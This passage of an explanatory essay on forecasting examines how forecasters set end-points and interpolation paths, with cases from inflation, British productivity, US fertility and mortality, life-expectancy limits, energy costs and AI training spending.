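Beyond the first quarter, other forecasts mostly did no better than the benchmark. Over all the years for which Federal Reserve staff forecasts were public, models that added unemployment, import prices and energy prices did not improve on it. The survey and the Federal Reserve's staff were much better at estimating the current quarter, for which they could use monthly data that the models lacked. The survey doesn't ask about every quarter up to two years ahead, so the researchers filled in the missing quarters by interpolating in a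 straight line to the long-run rate. The resulting forecasts beat the benchmark two years ahead but hardly improved on it in the intervening quarters. When the researchers extended the sample to 2019, only a combination of methods, weighted by their recent accuracy, was significantly better than the benchmark two years ahead.

The end-point was harder to improve on before the 2008 financial crisis than after it, when several methods, including a model based on unemployment, did better than the benchmark. A glide path is therefore useful because it takes little effort and is hard to beat by much. This is also consistent with Tallman and Zaman's finding that surveyed long-run rates improve a statistical model's inflation forecasts when added through entropic tilting.

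### Why inflation suits the method

A central bank with an inflation target tries to bring inflation to the end-point. The Federal Reserve, for example, announced a target of 2% in January 2012. It can raise interest rates to reduce spending when inflation is above the target, and cut them when inflation is below it. No institution acts in this way to bring the sales of a product or the number of electric cars in a district to a forecast's end-point.

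The forecaster still has to judge whether the central bank will hit its target, and how soon. From 2011 to 2019 the members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, regularly projected that inflation would return to 2% within a couple of years. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) shows that inflation mostly stayed between 1% and 2% and never settled at the target. The projections for one year ahead were still off by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because an end-point that is slightly too high adds little error when inflation stays close to it.

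Then inflation rose sharply. The table gives the mean absolute error, in percentage points, for inflation excluding food and energy. The dates show when people made the forecasts.

| Forecast for | Committee, 2011–19 | Committee, 2020–23 | Professional survey, 2011–19 | Professional survey, 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Next year | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.34 | 1.54 |
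| Year after next | 0.38 | 1.31 | 0.39 | 1.40 |

The committee's slightly smaller errors may only reflect timing, since it made its projections about a month after the survey. The two groups' close agreement is more striking, given that both were wrong. A forecaster who set a similar end-point in 2021 and checked it against other professionals' opinions would have found plenty of support for it.

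The path in the committee's December 2021 projections brought inflation back towards target too quickly. Inflation for 2021 was 4.5%, or 2.5 points above target. The median projection for 2022 was 2.7%, which implies that 72% of the gap would close within a year. Instead inflation rose to 4.7% in 2022. It then fell to 3.1% in 2023, against a projection of 2.3%, so a large part of the gap closed a year later than the committee expected.

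Households forecast inflation better than the professionals over this period, after doing worse before the pandemic. Their expectations began to rise in early 2020, when the professionals' fell, and households also expected high inflation to last. The Chicago Fed found that this advantage remained after allowing for households' habit of expecting higher inflation than professionals do, though one inflationary episode is a small sample.

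The professionals' confidence in a return to normal served them better when inflation was falling than when it was rising. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) presents a neural network for estimating the underlying trend of inflation and compares its forecasts with the survey's. In early 2021, the professionals expected inflation of 2.2% over the following year, and the outcome was 7.3%. The network would have forecast 3.8% or 3.9%, depending on the version. From the third quarter of 2022, however, the survey's typical error was only 0.5 points, while the network's was over 2, because it still forecast about 8% when inflation was already falling. The network's data showed that inflation had risen, but the economists also knew that central banks were raising interest rates to bring it down.

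#### A good end-point with a bad path

The Office for Budget Responsibility has produced the British government's official economic forecasts since 2010. In July 2020 it published a pandemic scenario with inflation at 2.0%, the Bank of England's target, in the financial year 2024–25. Actual inflation that year was 2.4%.

The scenario's inflation forecast looks very accurate at the five-year end-point, but it missed a rise in inflation that had mostly reversed by then. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) puts the total rise in prices over the five years at 23.8%, compared with 7.7% in the scenario. Government spending in 2024–25 was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and tax receipts were £180 billion higher, both partly because of that inflation.

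Later forecasts, made with knowledge of the surge, were less accurate at the end-point. In March 2023 the OBR expected inflation to fall below the target, to 0.6% in 2024–25. This was 1.7 points too low, mainly because the energy price shock affected wages and other prices more than the OBR had allowed for. Using the 2% target as the forecast for that year would have missed by 0.4 points. The March 2024 forecast of 1.6% was also less accurate than the target. This is only one year, but it supports using a plain end-point as a check on a more elaborate forecast.

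### Where surveyed long-run rates come from

The glide path takes the survey's long-run rate as given. In *Long-Run Inflation Expectations*, Fisher, Melosi and Rast (2025) used American survey responses going back to 1991 to examine how the individual forecasters behind that rate arrive at their answers. They found that forecasters overreact to news and that their errors often go uncorrected for years.

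Overreaction means that revisions tend to go too far. If someone raises a long-run forecast, the new figure is then more likely to prove too high. The usual test is a regression across many forecasts:

forecast − outcome = α + β × latest revision

With efficient forecasts, β is zero, because nobody could predict the error from the revision. A positive β indicates overreaction. If β were 0.4 and α zero, a forecaster who had just moved from 2.0% to 2.5% should expect the new figure to be 0.2 points too high, and 2.3% would be a better end-point. (The 0.4 is only for illustration.)

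To explain both faults, Fisher and colleagues fitted a model in which each forecaster tries to work out the underlying trend of inflation from inflation itself, public signals such as central bank statements, and private information or judgement. In the version of the model that fitted the data, forecasters trusted their private information too much, which made them overreact. They also underestimated how long a public signal could mislead them, which made their errors persist. A version with fully rational forecasters did not fit the data, and almost all the forecasters showed both biases.

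This helps explain why the average of a survey can be useful even if its respondents are overconfident. Averaging largely cancels their individual errors, though not the errors that come from a shared public signal.

Long-run forecasts hardly responded to current inflation, as one would expect if the central bank is credible. They responded more to public signals, but this response was much weaker when interest rates were near zero and the Federal Reserve could not cut them further. Fisher and colleagues infer that the interest rate is one of the main ways a central bank convinces people of its intentions.

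In late 2022 the average long-run inflation forecast was still at the 2% target, although the model's estimate of trend inflation was well above it. By the model's estimate, the forecasters were biased downwards, perhaps because of the Federal Reserve's reputation for fighting inflation. With this bias, a glide path still ends at 2% during a surge in inflation. Whether that is a strength depends on the central bank keeping its reputation, and the survey may not give much warning if the bank loses it.

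### Britain's productivity forecasts

The OBR also has to judge how fast productivity, or output per hour worked, will grow in the medium term. Its forecasts start from recent growth and rise towards the judged rate, as in the glide path. But no institution can bring productivity growth back to a target, and for more than a decade the predicted recovery repeatedly did not happen.

| Date | Judged growth at the end of the forecast |
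|---|---|
| About 2015 | around 2.2% a year |
| November 2017 | 1.2% |
| March 2025 | 1¼% |
| November 2025 | 1.0% |

In March 2025 the OBR acknowledged that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic. According to *Trend setters* (2025), a report by the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, productivity grew by an average of 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5% a year in the decade after it. The first assumption in the table therefore amounts to a full return to the pre-crisis rate.

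Errors in a growth rate accumulate, so their effect on the level of output is large. Suppose a forecaster expects growth to climb from 0.5% to 2.2% in five equal annual steps, but actual growth stays at 0.5%. The forecast of output in year five is then 5.2% too high. Had the forecaster assumed 2.2% growth from the first year, it would be 8.7% too high. These figures are illustrations rather than the OBR's actual errors. In this example, a gradual path reduces the error from a bad end-point but leaves much of it.

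Lowering the medium-term rate did not immediately lower the expected long-run rate. After the November 2017 cut, the OBR still assumed in its 2018 long-term projections that growth would reach 2.0% a year from 2030–31, but the recovery had moved further into the future. Forecasters should check their own revisions for this pattern, because outcomes can never disprove an end-point that is put back a year every year.

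#### Halfway between two eras

The OBR justified its end-point of 1.25% as roughly halfway between the growth rates before and after the crisis, which were 2.2% and 0.5%. The exact midpoint is 1.35%. An end-point of 1.25% gives the pre-crisis rate a weight of 44%, and an end-point of 1.0% gives it a weight of 29%.

Splitting the difference is reasonable when a forecaster has no idea which of two eras the future will resemble. It becomes harder to defend as evidence comes in. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the true trend is either 2.2% or 0.5%, that both seem equally likely at first, and that annual growth varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. After n years of growth averaging 0.5%, the odds in favour of the lower trend are

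e^(n × 1.7² ÷ (2 × 1.5²))

After five years the odds are about 25 to 1 against the higher trend, so its weight should have fallen from 50% to 4%. Real data are less clear-cut, because shocks last for more than a year, statisticians revise their figures, and a trend that has fallen can rise again. But a forecaster who still puts a weight of 44% on the old trend after fifteen years needs a reason to expect a change, because the growth figures alone no longer support that weight.

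*The Missing Link*, from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), attributes the OBR's persistent errors largely to the expectation that growth would return to its average, and finds too little analysis of what was happening to productivity. Most other forecasters made the same mistake. The errors contributed to missed targets for government debt.

#### The cut of November 2025

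After a review over the summer, the OBR lowered its assumption again. Moore, in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*, gives the new path for trend productivity growth, which starts at 0.7% in 2026, is 0.8% in each of the next two years, then rises to 0.9% and finally to 1.0% in 2030. A straight line from 0.7% to 1.0% would pass through 0.775%, 0.85% and 0.925%, so the published path is linear to within rounding. Productivity rises by 4.3% over the five years, compared with 5.1% if it grew by 1.0% every year.

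The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) put average economic growth at 1.5% a year, 0.3 points lower than in March, because of weaker productivity growth. The OBR also raised its forecasts of wages and prices, so the effect on tax revenue was much smaller than the cut in growth suggests. Before any new policies, it expected £16 billion more in tax receipts in 2029–30 than it had in March.

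The OBR's record suggests that the cut came late. The Institute for Fiscal Studies had called the forecasts historically over-optimistic eight months earlier, in *OBR successive forecasts for productivity growth and out-turn* (2025). But the think tank IPPR argued before the Budget, in *Navigating in the fog*, that a cut would be premature. It said that recent data were in line with the OBR's existing forecast, that the figures were uncertain, and that a lower forecast would push the government into damaging tax rises or spending cuts.

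The last of these is a reason to change the government's budget rules or its response to them, but it has no bearing on how fast productivity will grow. The argument about data is stronger, because official productivity figures depend on a household survey of the workforce that has had serious problems. City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway* quotes economists at the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, who calculated from tax records that productivity had grown by 2.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2025. They thought it too pessimistic to assume that productivity would stay almost stagnant forever, and mentioned AI as a possible source of faster growth.

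The OBR did not go that far, since its forecast still rises to twice the post-crisis average. One good year is also weak evidence when annual figures vary so much. The published record supports the claim that the OBR acted too late more strongly than the claim that it went too far, which can't be judged until the outcome is known.

In March 2026 the OBR's *Other news* described its interim forecast as little changed from November. The November 2025 forecast and the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, both discuss official revisions to earlier economic data.

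#### The OBR's defence

The OBR prefers to call the gaps between its forecasts and the outcomes "differences". Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2017) explains that "errors" would be unfair because nobody could have avoided many of them. The OBR's forecasts assume that government policy won't change and that no new shocks will arrive, and both assumptions usually fail.

This is a fair defence of any single forecast. It works less well for a series of misses in the same direction, since unforeseeable shocks should sometimes make productivity higher than expected. Most other forecasters were too optimistic as well, but that doesn't explain why they and the OBR all kept expecting a recovery. However, forecasts made every six months for overlapping five-year periods are far from independent. Ten forecasts that are too high may repeat one mistaken judgement, so they are weaker evidence of a general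 bias than ten independent errors would be.

The OBR now publishes alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast. In March 2025 it calculated that if trend growth stayed at 0.3% a year, productivity in 2029 would be 3.2% lower than in the central forecast. In its more optimistic scenario, productivity would be 1.3% higher, a difference less than half as large.

Some critics would replace most of the judgement with a rule. David Miles, a member of the committee that runs the OBR, has described much of the process as "a finger-in-the-air exercise", and City AM's opinion piece *Make the OBR boring again* proposes a moving average of the past five to seven years. If growth dropped suddenly from 2.2% to 0.5%, a six-year average would reach 1.35% after three years and 0.5% after six, much faster than the OBR managed. The rule would take just as long to reflect a genuine recovery, and a pandemic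 would distort it for six years. It would work well as a baseline, provided the OBR could depart from it and had to explain why when it did.

### Changing a model's forecasts by hand

Most economic forecasters who use a model also adjust it. A large model has separate equations for variables such as consumer spending, wages and investment. A forecaster who distrusts one of these equations can add a number, which economists call an add factor, to its result in each future quarter. The add factor may account for something outside the model, such as an expected strike, or correct for an equation whose recent results have been too low.

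Add factors can have larger effects than the forecaster intends, because many equations carry part of one quarter's value into the next. Suppose an equation carries forward a share ρ, and the forecaster adds a every quarter. After h quarters the forecast has moved by

a × (1 − ρ^h) ÷ (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 and a = 1, the change is 1 in the first quarter, 1.5 in the second, 1.75 in the third and 1.88 in the fourth. A forecaster who wants the series to be 1 point higher after four quarters therefore needs to add only 0.53 each quarter. It is safer to choose the end-point first and solve for the add factor than to choose the add factor first and see what end-point results.

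*The role of judgment in macroeconomic forecasting accuracy* (McNees, 1990) examines whether judgemental adjustment makes forecasts more accurate. McNees first compared four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models with three models that ran mechanically. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate overall, with important exceptions, but the forecasters may also have had better models. The second comparison is more informative because it set adjusted forecasts against mechanical ones from the same model. Adjustment improved accuracy more often than not, again with significant exceptions.

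He also found a clear tendency to adjust too much. The two findings are compatible under the break-even rule, because a modeller who raises a growth forecast by 1 point when 0.7 would have been right still cuts the error from 0.7 to 0.3. Company planners also tend to overshoot when they raise sales forecasts, often by enough to cancel the benefit.

The evidence is old, and models and data have improved since 1990. Newer research mostly uses surveys, so researchers can't see the model's forecast before the economist changed it. Judgement remains important in survey forecasts. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2019 study of the European Central Bank's survey in which only 10% of forecasters relied entirely on statistical models for their long-run inflation forecasts.

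Bianchi and others (2022) used machine learning to build a benchmark forecast from public information and compared survey answers with it. Respondents typically gave too much weight to their own judgement and too little to the public data. McNees had found something similar three decades earlier with a quite different method.

Judgement can still be useful when forecasters give it too much weight. Other research splits survey forecasts into a part that a model could explain and a part that reflects the forecaster's extra information about the future. The extra information makes forecasts more accurate on average, but it also accounts for much of the disagreement between forecasters. It also makes their errors partly predictable, which means they could have used the information better.

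The OBR underreacted in its productivity forecasts, changing its assumption slowly and mostly in one direction. Had it overreacted, it would have cut the assumption sharply after the first few bad years and perhaps raised it again after a good one. Shrinking each new adjustment would help a forecaster who overreacts, but it would have made the OBR even slower.

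## Judged end-points in population and technology forecasts

Population forecasters set end-points much further ahead than economists do. Pension actuaries need to estimate how many people will be paying in and drawing out in 2080, so they choose a long-run birth rate and a long-run pace of decline in death rates, then interpolate from today's values to both. Technology forecasters make similar judgements about costs and spending. Most of these forecasts can't yet be checked against outcomes, but enough can be to show where such end-points tend to go wrong.

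### Births in the United States

The trustees of Social Security, the American public pension system, publish 75-year projections every year. Their *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) contains a best estimate and two alternatives, called low-cost and high-cost for their effect on the system's finances. The low-cost version therefore has more births and shorter lives.

The trustees measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and had children at the current rate for each age. The rate was an estimated 1.59 in 2025. The trustees' best estimate is a rise to 1.75 by 2050, with no change after that. From 2050, the rate is 2.10 in the low-cost scenario and 1.40 in the high-cost scenario.

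The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) gives the yearly path. The table compares it with a straight line and with the path in the previous year's report, which ended at 1.90.

| Year | 2025 report | 2026 report | Share of the rise completed | Straight line to 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.637 | 1.590 | 0% | 1.590 |
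| 2030 | 1.719 | 1.613 | 14% | 1.622 |
| 2035 | 1.804 | 1.661 | 44% | 1.654 |
| 2040 | 1.872 | 1.722 | 83% | 1.686 |
| 2045 | 1.896 | 1.746 | 98% | 1.718 |
| 2050 | 1.900 | 1.750 | 100% | 1.750 |

The trustees' path is S-shaped because the actuaries project birth rates separately for each age, and the rates for younger women settle before those for older women. This shape makes the end-point hard to test early. The path rises by only 0.004 a year at first, so several years of flat data would fit it almost perfectly. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes its own projections for Congress, instead expects fertility to fall to 1.53 births per woman by 2035 and then stay about level.

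The trustees do have an explanation for the rise. If women postpone having children, the fertility rate drops for a while and recovers when the postponed births arrive. This has happened before. Fertility fell from 3.68 children per woman in 1957 to 1.74 in 1976. Extending that fall in a straight line would have given 0.31 in 1990, and extending the percentage decline would have given 1.00. The actual figure was 2.07, largely because women in their thirties began to have more children.

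The present decline looks less like a postponement. It began after 2007, when the rate was 2.12, and women who were 20 to 24 then are now about 40. Birth rates for women in their early thirties have stayed roughly level since 2007, and those for women in their late thirties have risen more slowly than before. The Social Security Administration lists 18 other countries, and fertility did not rise in any of them over the latest ten years. Seven have rates of 1.3 or less, yet the actuaries consider it highly unlikely that the American rate will stay below 1.40 for long. They cite the country's "cultural and economic climate" but give little explanation of how it would keep the rate above that limit.

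The old end-point has a poor record. In 2015 an official panel of outside experts recommended 1.90, when the actual fertility rate was 1.84. By 2024 the rate had dropped to 1.598, just below the 1.60 that the trustees still used as their high-cost long-run value in 2025.

The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College welcomed the 2026 cut as a "long-overdue recognition that fertility will not rebound". But the trustees still forecast a rebound, of 10% instead of 16%. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Social Security outlook dimmed by still-optimistic fertility projections* think the new figure is still too high, and one, Boccia, estimates that the trustees understate the system's shortfall by almost 10%.

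We can check that estimate roughly. Lowering the end-point by 0.15 worsened the 75-year balance by about 0.33% of taxable payroll, the earnings on which people pay Social Security tax. At the same rate, lowering it by another 0.22, to the Congressional Budget Office's 1.53, would worsen the balance by about 0.48% of payroll, which is about 11% of the projected shortfall of 4.42%.

### Death rates

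The trustees' end-point for mortality is a rate of change. In their best estimate, the death rate, adjusted for the population's age and sex, falls by an average of 0.71% a year after 2050. Errors in such an end-point compound. Over 50 years, a fall of 0.71% a year lowers death rates by 30%, while the 1% a year that expert panels recommended in 2015 and 2019 would lower them by 39%.

The actuaries derive the 0.71% from separate judgements about six groups of causes of death and five age groups. At ages 65 to 84, for example, they assume that deaths from heart and circulatory disease will eventually fall by 1.9% a year and deaths from dementia by 0.1%. They start from recent trends, leaving out the pandemic years 2020 to 2023, and move quickly towards the long-run rates, which apply in full from 2050.

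Forecasting deaths by cause makes the decline in the total slow down even if each cause declines at a constant rate. Suppose two causes each account for half of all deaths, and one declines by 2% a year while the other doesn't decline at all. The total falls by 1% in the first year. After 50 years the first cause accounts for only 27% of deaths, so the total is falling by 0.53% a year. The slowdown is real if the second cause stays untreatable, but medical researchers may well focus on it once it becomes the main cause of death. The actuaries allow for some of this by assuming progress against causes that have been getting worse.

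The main alternative is to extrapolate. The method of the demographers Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter describes the death rate at age x in year t as

ln(death rate) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t)

Here a(x) is the average level at that age, k(t) is a single index of mortality for the whole population, and b(x) is how strongly that age responds to the index. The forecaster extends k(t) by its average yearly change in the past, then uses it to calculate death rates at every age. The forecaster doesn't have to judge an end-point but does have to choose which years to average. Lee and Carter long used data from 1900 onwards and in 2015 suggested starting in 1950, which gives faster improvement for people over 65.

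The choice matters because American death rates have fallen in bursts. The Social Security Administration divides the years since 1900 into seven periods. The table uses its figures to test two forecasts of each period's yearly decline, one based on the period just before and the other on the average of all years since 1900.

| Period | Actual decline per year | Forecast from previous period | Forecast from average since 1900 |
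|---|---|---|---|
| 1936–54 | 2.13% | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| 1954–68 | 0.02% | 2.13% | 1.15% |
| 1968–82 | 1.99% | 0.02% | 0.92% |
| 1982–99 | 0.60% | 1.99% | 1.10% |
| 1999–2009 | 1.61% | 0.60% | 1.01% |
| 2009–24 | 0.44% | 1.61% | 1.07% |
| Average miss, in points | | 1.52 | 0.90 |

The long average did much better than the recent trend. The test exaggerates the difference, because the actuaries drew the period boundaries with hindsight, where the pace changed. Even so, the result supports moving from the current rate towards a long-run one, as both the trustees and Lee and Carter do in different ways. The long average was too high for each of the last two slow periods, and the trustees' 0.71% is below the 1.00% average since 1900.

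The two approaches have given similar results for the United States. Lee's 2016 projections, from data for 1950 to 2011, implied about the same 75-year balance for Social Security as the trustees' assumptions. The Congressional Budget Office extends each age group's average decline in mortality between 1950 and 2019 and projects a life expectancy of 82.3 years in 2056. The trustees project 81.7 years and the Census Bureau 83.8, so the trustees' figure is closer to this extrapolation than to the Census Bureau's figure.

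### The British actuaries' path

British pension schemes and insurers commonly use a model from the Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), a company owned by the actuaries' professional body. The model estimates how fast death rates are falling now, and the user chooses the long-run rate of decline. The CMI uses 1.5% a year in its illustrations because many users choose that rate, but it doesn't recommend a figure.

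In a consultation paper on the model, the CMI (2016) gives the formula for the path. If I is the initial rate of improvement, L the long-run rate and T the number of years it takes to get there, the rate after t years is

L + (I − L) × (1 − 3(t/T)² + 2(t/T)³) + slope × t × (1 − t/T)²

Without the last term, the path is the S-shaped one described earlier for multipliers, with half the change completed at the midpoint. The slope allows for improvements that are already speeding up or slowing down. The standard version sets the slope to zero because estimates of it are unstable. The CMI's estimate was +0.09 points a year in 2011 and −0.15 in 2015.

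The table shows what those two slopes would do to a forecast that starts at 0.5% and reaches 1.5% after 20 years.

| Years ahead | No slope | Slope of +0.09 | Slope of −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 0.66% | 0.91% | 0.23% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 1.23% | 0.63% |
| 15 | 1.34% | 1.43% | 1.20% |
| 20 | 1.50% | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| Total fall in death rates | 18% | 21% | 14% |

For pension costs, the end-point matters more than the path. With a long-run rate of 1%, the CMI valued a lifetime income of £1 a year for a 65-year-old man at £16.00. Raising the long-run rate to 2% increased this value by 3.0%. Changing the path so that either all or none of the gap between the initial and long-run rates remained at the midpoint moved the value by only 0.8%.

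The CMI also acknowledges an inconsistency that affects any forecaster who interpolates over a fixed number of years and restarts at each update. In the example, the path reaches 0.507% after one year. If this forecast proves exactly right and the forecaster begins a new 20-year path from 0.507%, the forecast for the original year ten falls from 1.00% to 0.93%, although nothing unexpected has happened. If this happens every year for 20 years, the improvement rate will have risen to only 0.64% instead of 1.5%, even though every one-year forecast was correct.

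The British productivity forecasts had a similar fault, because the predicted recovery kept moving into the future. The forecaster can avoid this by fixing the calendar year of the end-point, or by using a path on which the gap shrinks by the same percentage each year, as in the inflation glide path. Such a path has no arrival date, so restarting it does not change the forecast. The CMI considered a change of this kind but decided it would make the model too complicated.

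Death rates in England and Wales fell by an average of more than 2% a year for most of 2002 to 2011, then by around 0.5% a year, a slowdown that would have been hard to forecast with any method. Eight years at 2% lowers death rates by 15%, while eight years at 0.5% lowers them by only 4%. Interpolating would hardly have helped, because a 20-year S-shaped path from 2% to 1.5% stays close to 2% at first and gives a 14% fall over the first eight years.

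*Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities in the UK, Germany*, a review of the evidence, dates the slowdown to around 2012 in many high-income countries, not only Britain, well before the pandemic. The slowdown is not clearly permanent. Death rates in England and Wales reached a record low in 2025, 6% below their 2015–19 average, although the rate for people aged 20 to 59 was 2% above its average for those years.

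### Limits to life expectancy

Experts have often set an end-point by asking how long people could live. In 1928, when American life expectancy was about 57, the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could ever reach, given the knowledge of the time, and calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. Non-Maori women in New Zealand had already exceeded that maximum, with a life expectancy of 65.93 in 1921, but Dublin had no data for New Zealand.

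Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, collected predicted limits to life expectancy and compared them with the highest national figure in the world each year. For women, this record had risen almost in a straight line for 160 years, by nearly three months a year, from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan. The limits published between 1928 and 1990 had all been passed, on average five years after publication. In the last of these, Olshansky and others (1990) wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years without a breakthrough in slowing ageing, a limit that Japanese women passed in 1996.

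The average of five years leaves out some more recent limits that no country had exceeded by 2002, so it makes the predictions look somewhat worse than they were. The best of many countries is also more likely to exceed a limit than any particular country is. But the limits were exceeded so consistently that the predictions were still poor, even allowing for both points. Dublin in effect assumed that there would be no important medical discoveries.

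Oeppen and Vaupel concluded that official forecasters should extend the long-run trend. The clearest comparison is for Japan, where the official forecast of 1997 put life expectancy for men and women combined at 82.95 years in 2050, and an extrapolation of death rates since 1950 gave 90.91. The table compares straight lines from the actual figure in 2000 to each end-point with the figures in the Social Security Administration's memorandum.

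| Japan | Line to official forecast | Actual | Line to extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| 2019 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| 2023 | 82.0 | 84.1 | 85.7 |
| 2050 | 82.95 | | 90.91 |

In 2012, Japan passed the level officially forecast for 2050. The extrapolation was only half a year too high in 2019, but the gap has since widened to 1.6 years, partly because of the pandemic.

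Record life expectancy has risen more slowly since the article appeared. Japan's life expectancy for men and women together rose by 0.26 years per year from 1980 to 2000 and by 0.17 from 2000 to 2019. In the United States it rose by a total of 1.8 years between 2000 and 2023. Oeppen and Vaupel's scenario for American women, a life expectancy of 92.5 to 101.5 in 2070, now looks far too high, and the official forecast of 83.9 that they criticised looks much more reasonable than it did in 2002.

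Some demographers never accepted that the record was one straight line. *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy and in Child, Adult and Senior Survival Slowing?* describes work by Vallin and Meslé, who split the record into segments, each with its own slope and cause. On that view, a forecaster who extends the line assumes that a new cause of progress will arrive whenever an old one runs out.

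Preventing deaths among young children used to raise life expectancy substantially, but in high-income countries few such deaths remain. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, applied several forecasting methods to people born in these countries between 1939 and 2000. They found substantially slower gains than for earlier generations, and attributed more than half of the slowdown to the trend in deaths before the age of five. If 10% of children die before five and would otherwise have lived another 75 years, preventing those deaths adds 7.5 years to life expectancy, but if only 0.5% die, it adds less than five months.

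This doesn't mean that longevity has reached a ceiling. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* points out that many experts also thought progress was exhausted in the 1960s, after infectious diseases had receded, but better prevention and treatment of heart disease proved them wrong. The American figures in the earlier table show the same change, from almost no improvement before 1968 to 2% a year afterwards.

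### Energy technology

Both experts and trend-based methods have expected too little progress in energy technologies, and the experts have done worse. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared earlier forecasts for six technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Some forecasts were expert judgements collected in structured surveys, and the others came from simple models fitted to data available at the time.

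The models' central forecasts were closer to the outcome, and their ranges contained it much more often. Nearly all the methods underestimated how far costs would fall, which Meng and colleagues attribute to policies and market forces that changed the whole sector. Extrapolation failed here too, because the trend became steeper.

Some technology forecasting models use Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Their cost forecasts therefore depend on a forecast of how much the industry will produce. For solar power, the best-known official projections come from the International Energy Agency. For years, its main scenarios showed annual installations levelling off near the rate at the time, but installations kept growing.

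In an invented example, an industry has installed 400 units in total, 100 of them in the past year, and each doubling of the total lowers cost by 20%. If installations stay at 100 a year, the total reaches 900 in five years and cost falls by 23%. If they grow by 30% a year, as in the running example, the total reaches 1,576 and cost falls by 36%. A forecaster who knows the learning rate exactly but assumes flat installations will therefore forecast a cost about 20% too high. Because cheaper panels attract more buyers, overestimating cost also leads the forecaster to underestimate installations further.

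### The cost of training AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts forecast long-term risks. They worked in teams over four months and had to explain their forecasts. Two questions asked for end-points that matter to AI forecasts. One was how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. The other was how much more efficiently developers could train an image classifier by 2024 and 2030.

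Hadshar and the institute later compared the answers with Epoch AI's estimates, which mostly extend past trends. The growth ranges in the table are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's are 80% intervals and the tournament's come from the forecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
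| Growth in spending per year | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Growth in training efficiency per year | 23–58% | 41–70% | 62–350% |

The superforecasters' median for 2024 was below what Epoch AI thought a developer could already have spent in 2023. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2024) later put the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, a model from December 2023, at $191 million, more than three times the $60 million the experts had forecast for 2024. Even if that forecast grew by 19.5% a year, the top of the experts' range, it would reach only $175 million in 2030.

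Experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. On this question, discussion seems to have made the forecasts less accurate on balance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known outcomes by mid-2025.

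The forecasters gave written reasons for their low numbers. Several teams noted that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for some years and expected that to continue. Others expected tighter budgets at technology companies, a shortage of training text, or cheaper chips that would make higher spending unnecessary. These were real considerations, but nobody seems to have estimated how much spending each would prevent. The forecasters also finished in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a surge of investment.

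Pure extrapolation would have been far less accurate than the forecasters' medians. One team noted that an older trend in spending, continued from 2018, would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, and rejected it because that was more than the total budget of even the largest companies. Actual spending was a few times higher than the forecasters' medians and about a thousand times lower than the old trend implied.

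The efficiency forecasts departed less from their trend than they appear to in the table. Efficiency on the image task had improved 44-fold in seven years, or 72% a year, and the top of the experts' range was 70%. Epoch AI's range is higher, but it also covers language models. One team argued that progress would slow because a rate like this is "very hard to sustain" and such rates "usually revert to the mean". The team didn't say what the mean was or what would bring progress back to it.

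Small differences in these inputs had large effects. Epoch AI's model estimated when AI would raise world output by more than 15% in a year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters', mostly because of slower forecast growth in spending. When asked directly, superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance of such growth by 2070, while the model gave 53% with their inputs.

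It is too early to check the spending forecasts for 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, estimated that the largest models of 2030 would need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars if trends continued. This estimate includes the cost of building data centres, so it isn't directly comparable with the cost of one training run. Epoch AI also listed things that could stop the trend, such as a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, or shortages of chips and power.

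### Limits with and without a mechanism

In many of the failures above, the forecaster saw a trend, felt that it could not last, and chose an end-point near the present or some earlier average without identifying what would stop the trend or when. Examples are Dublin's maximum, Japan's official life expectancy forecasts and the forecasts of flat solar installations. Trend damping probably contributed.

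The tournament shows that naming a cause is not enough either, because the forecaster also needs to know its size. In these examples, the distance to each useful limit could be measured. Child deaths cannot fall below zero, and a company cannot spend more than it can raise. A forecaster can calculate how soon the trend will reach such a limit.

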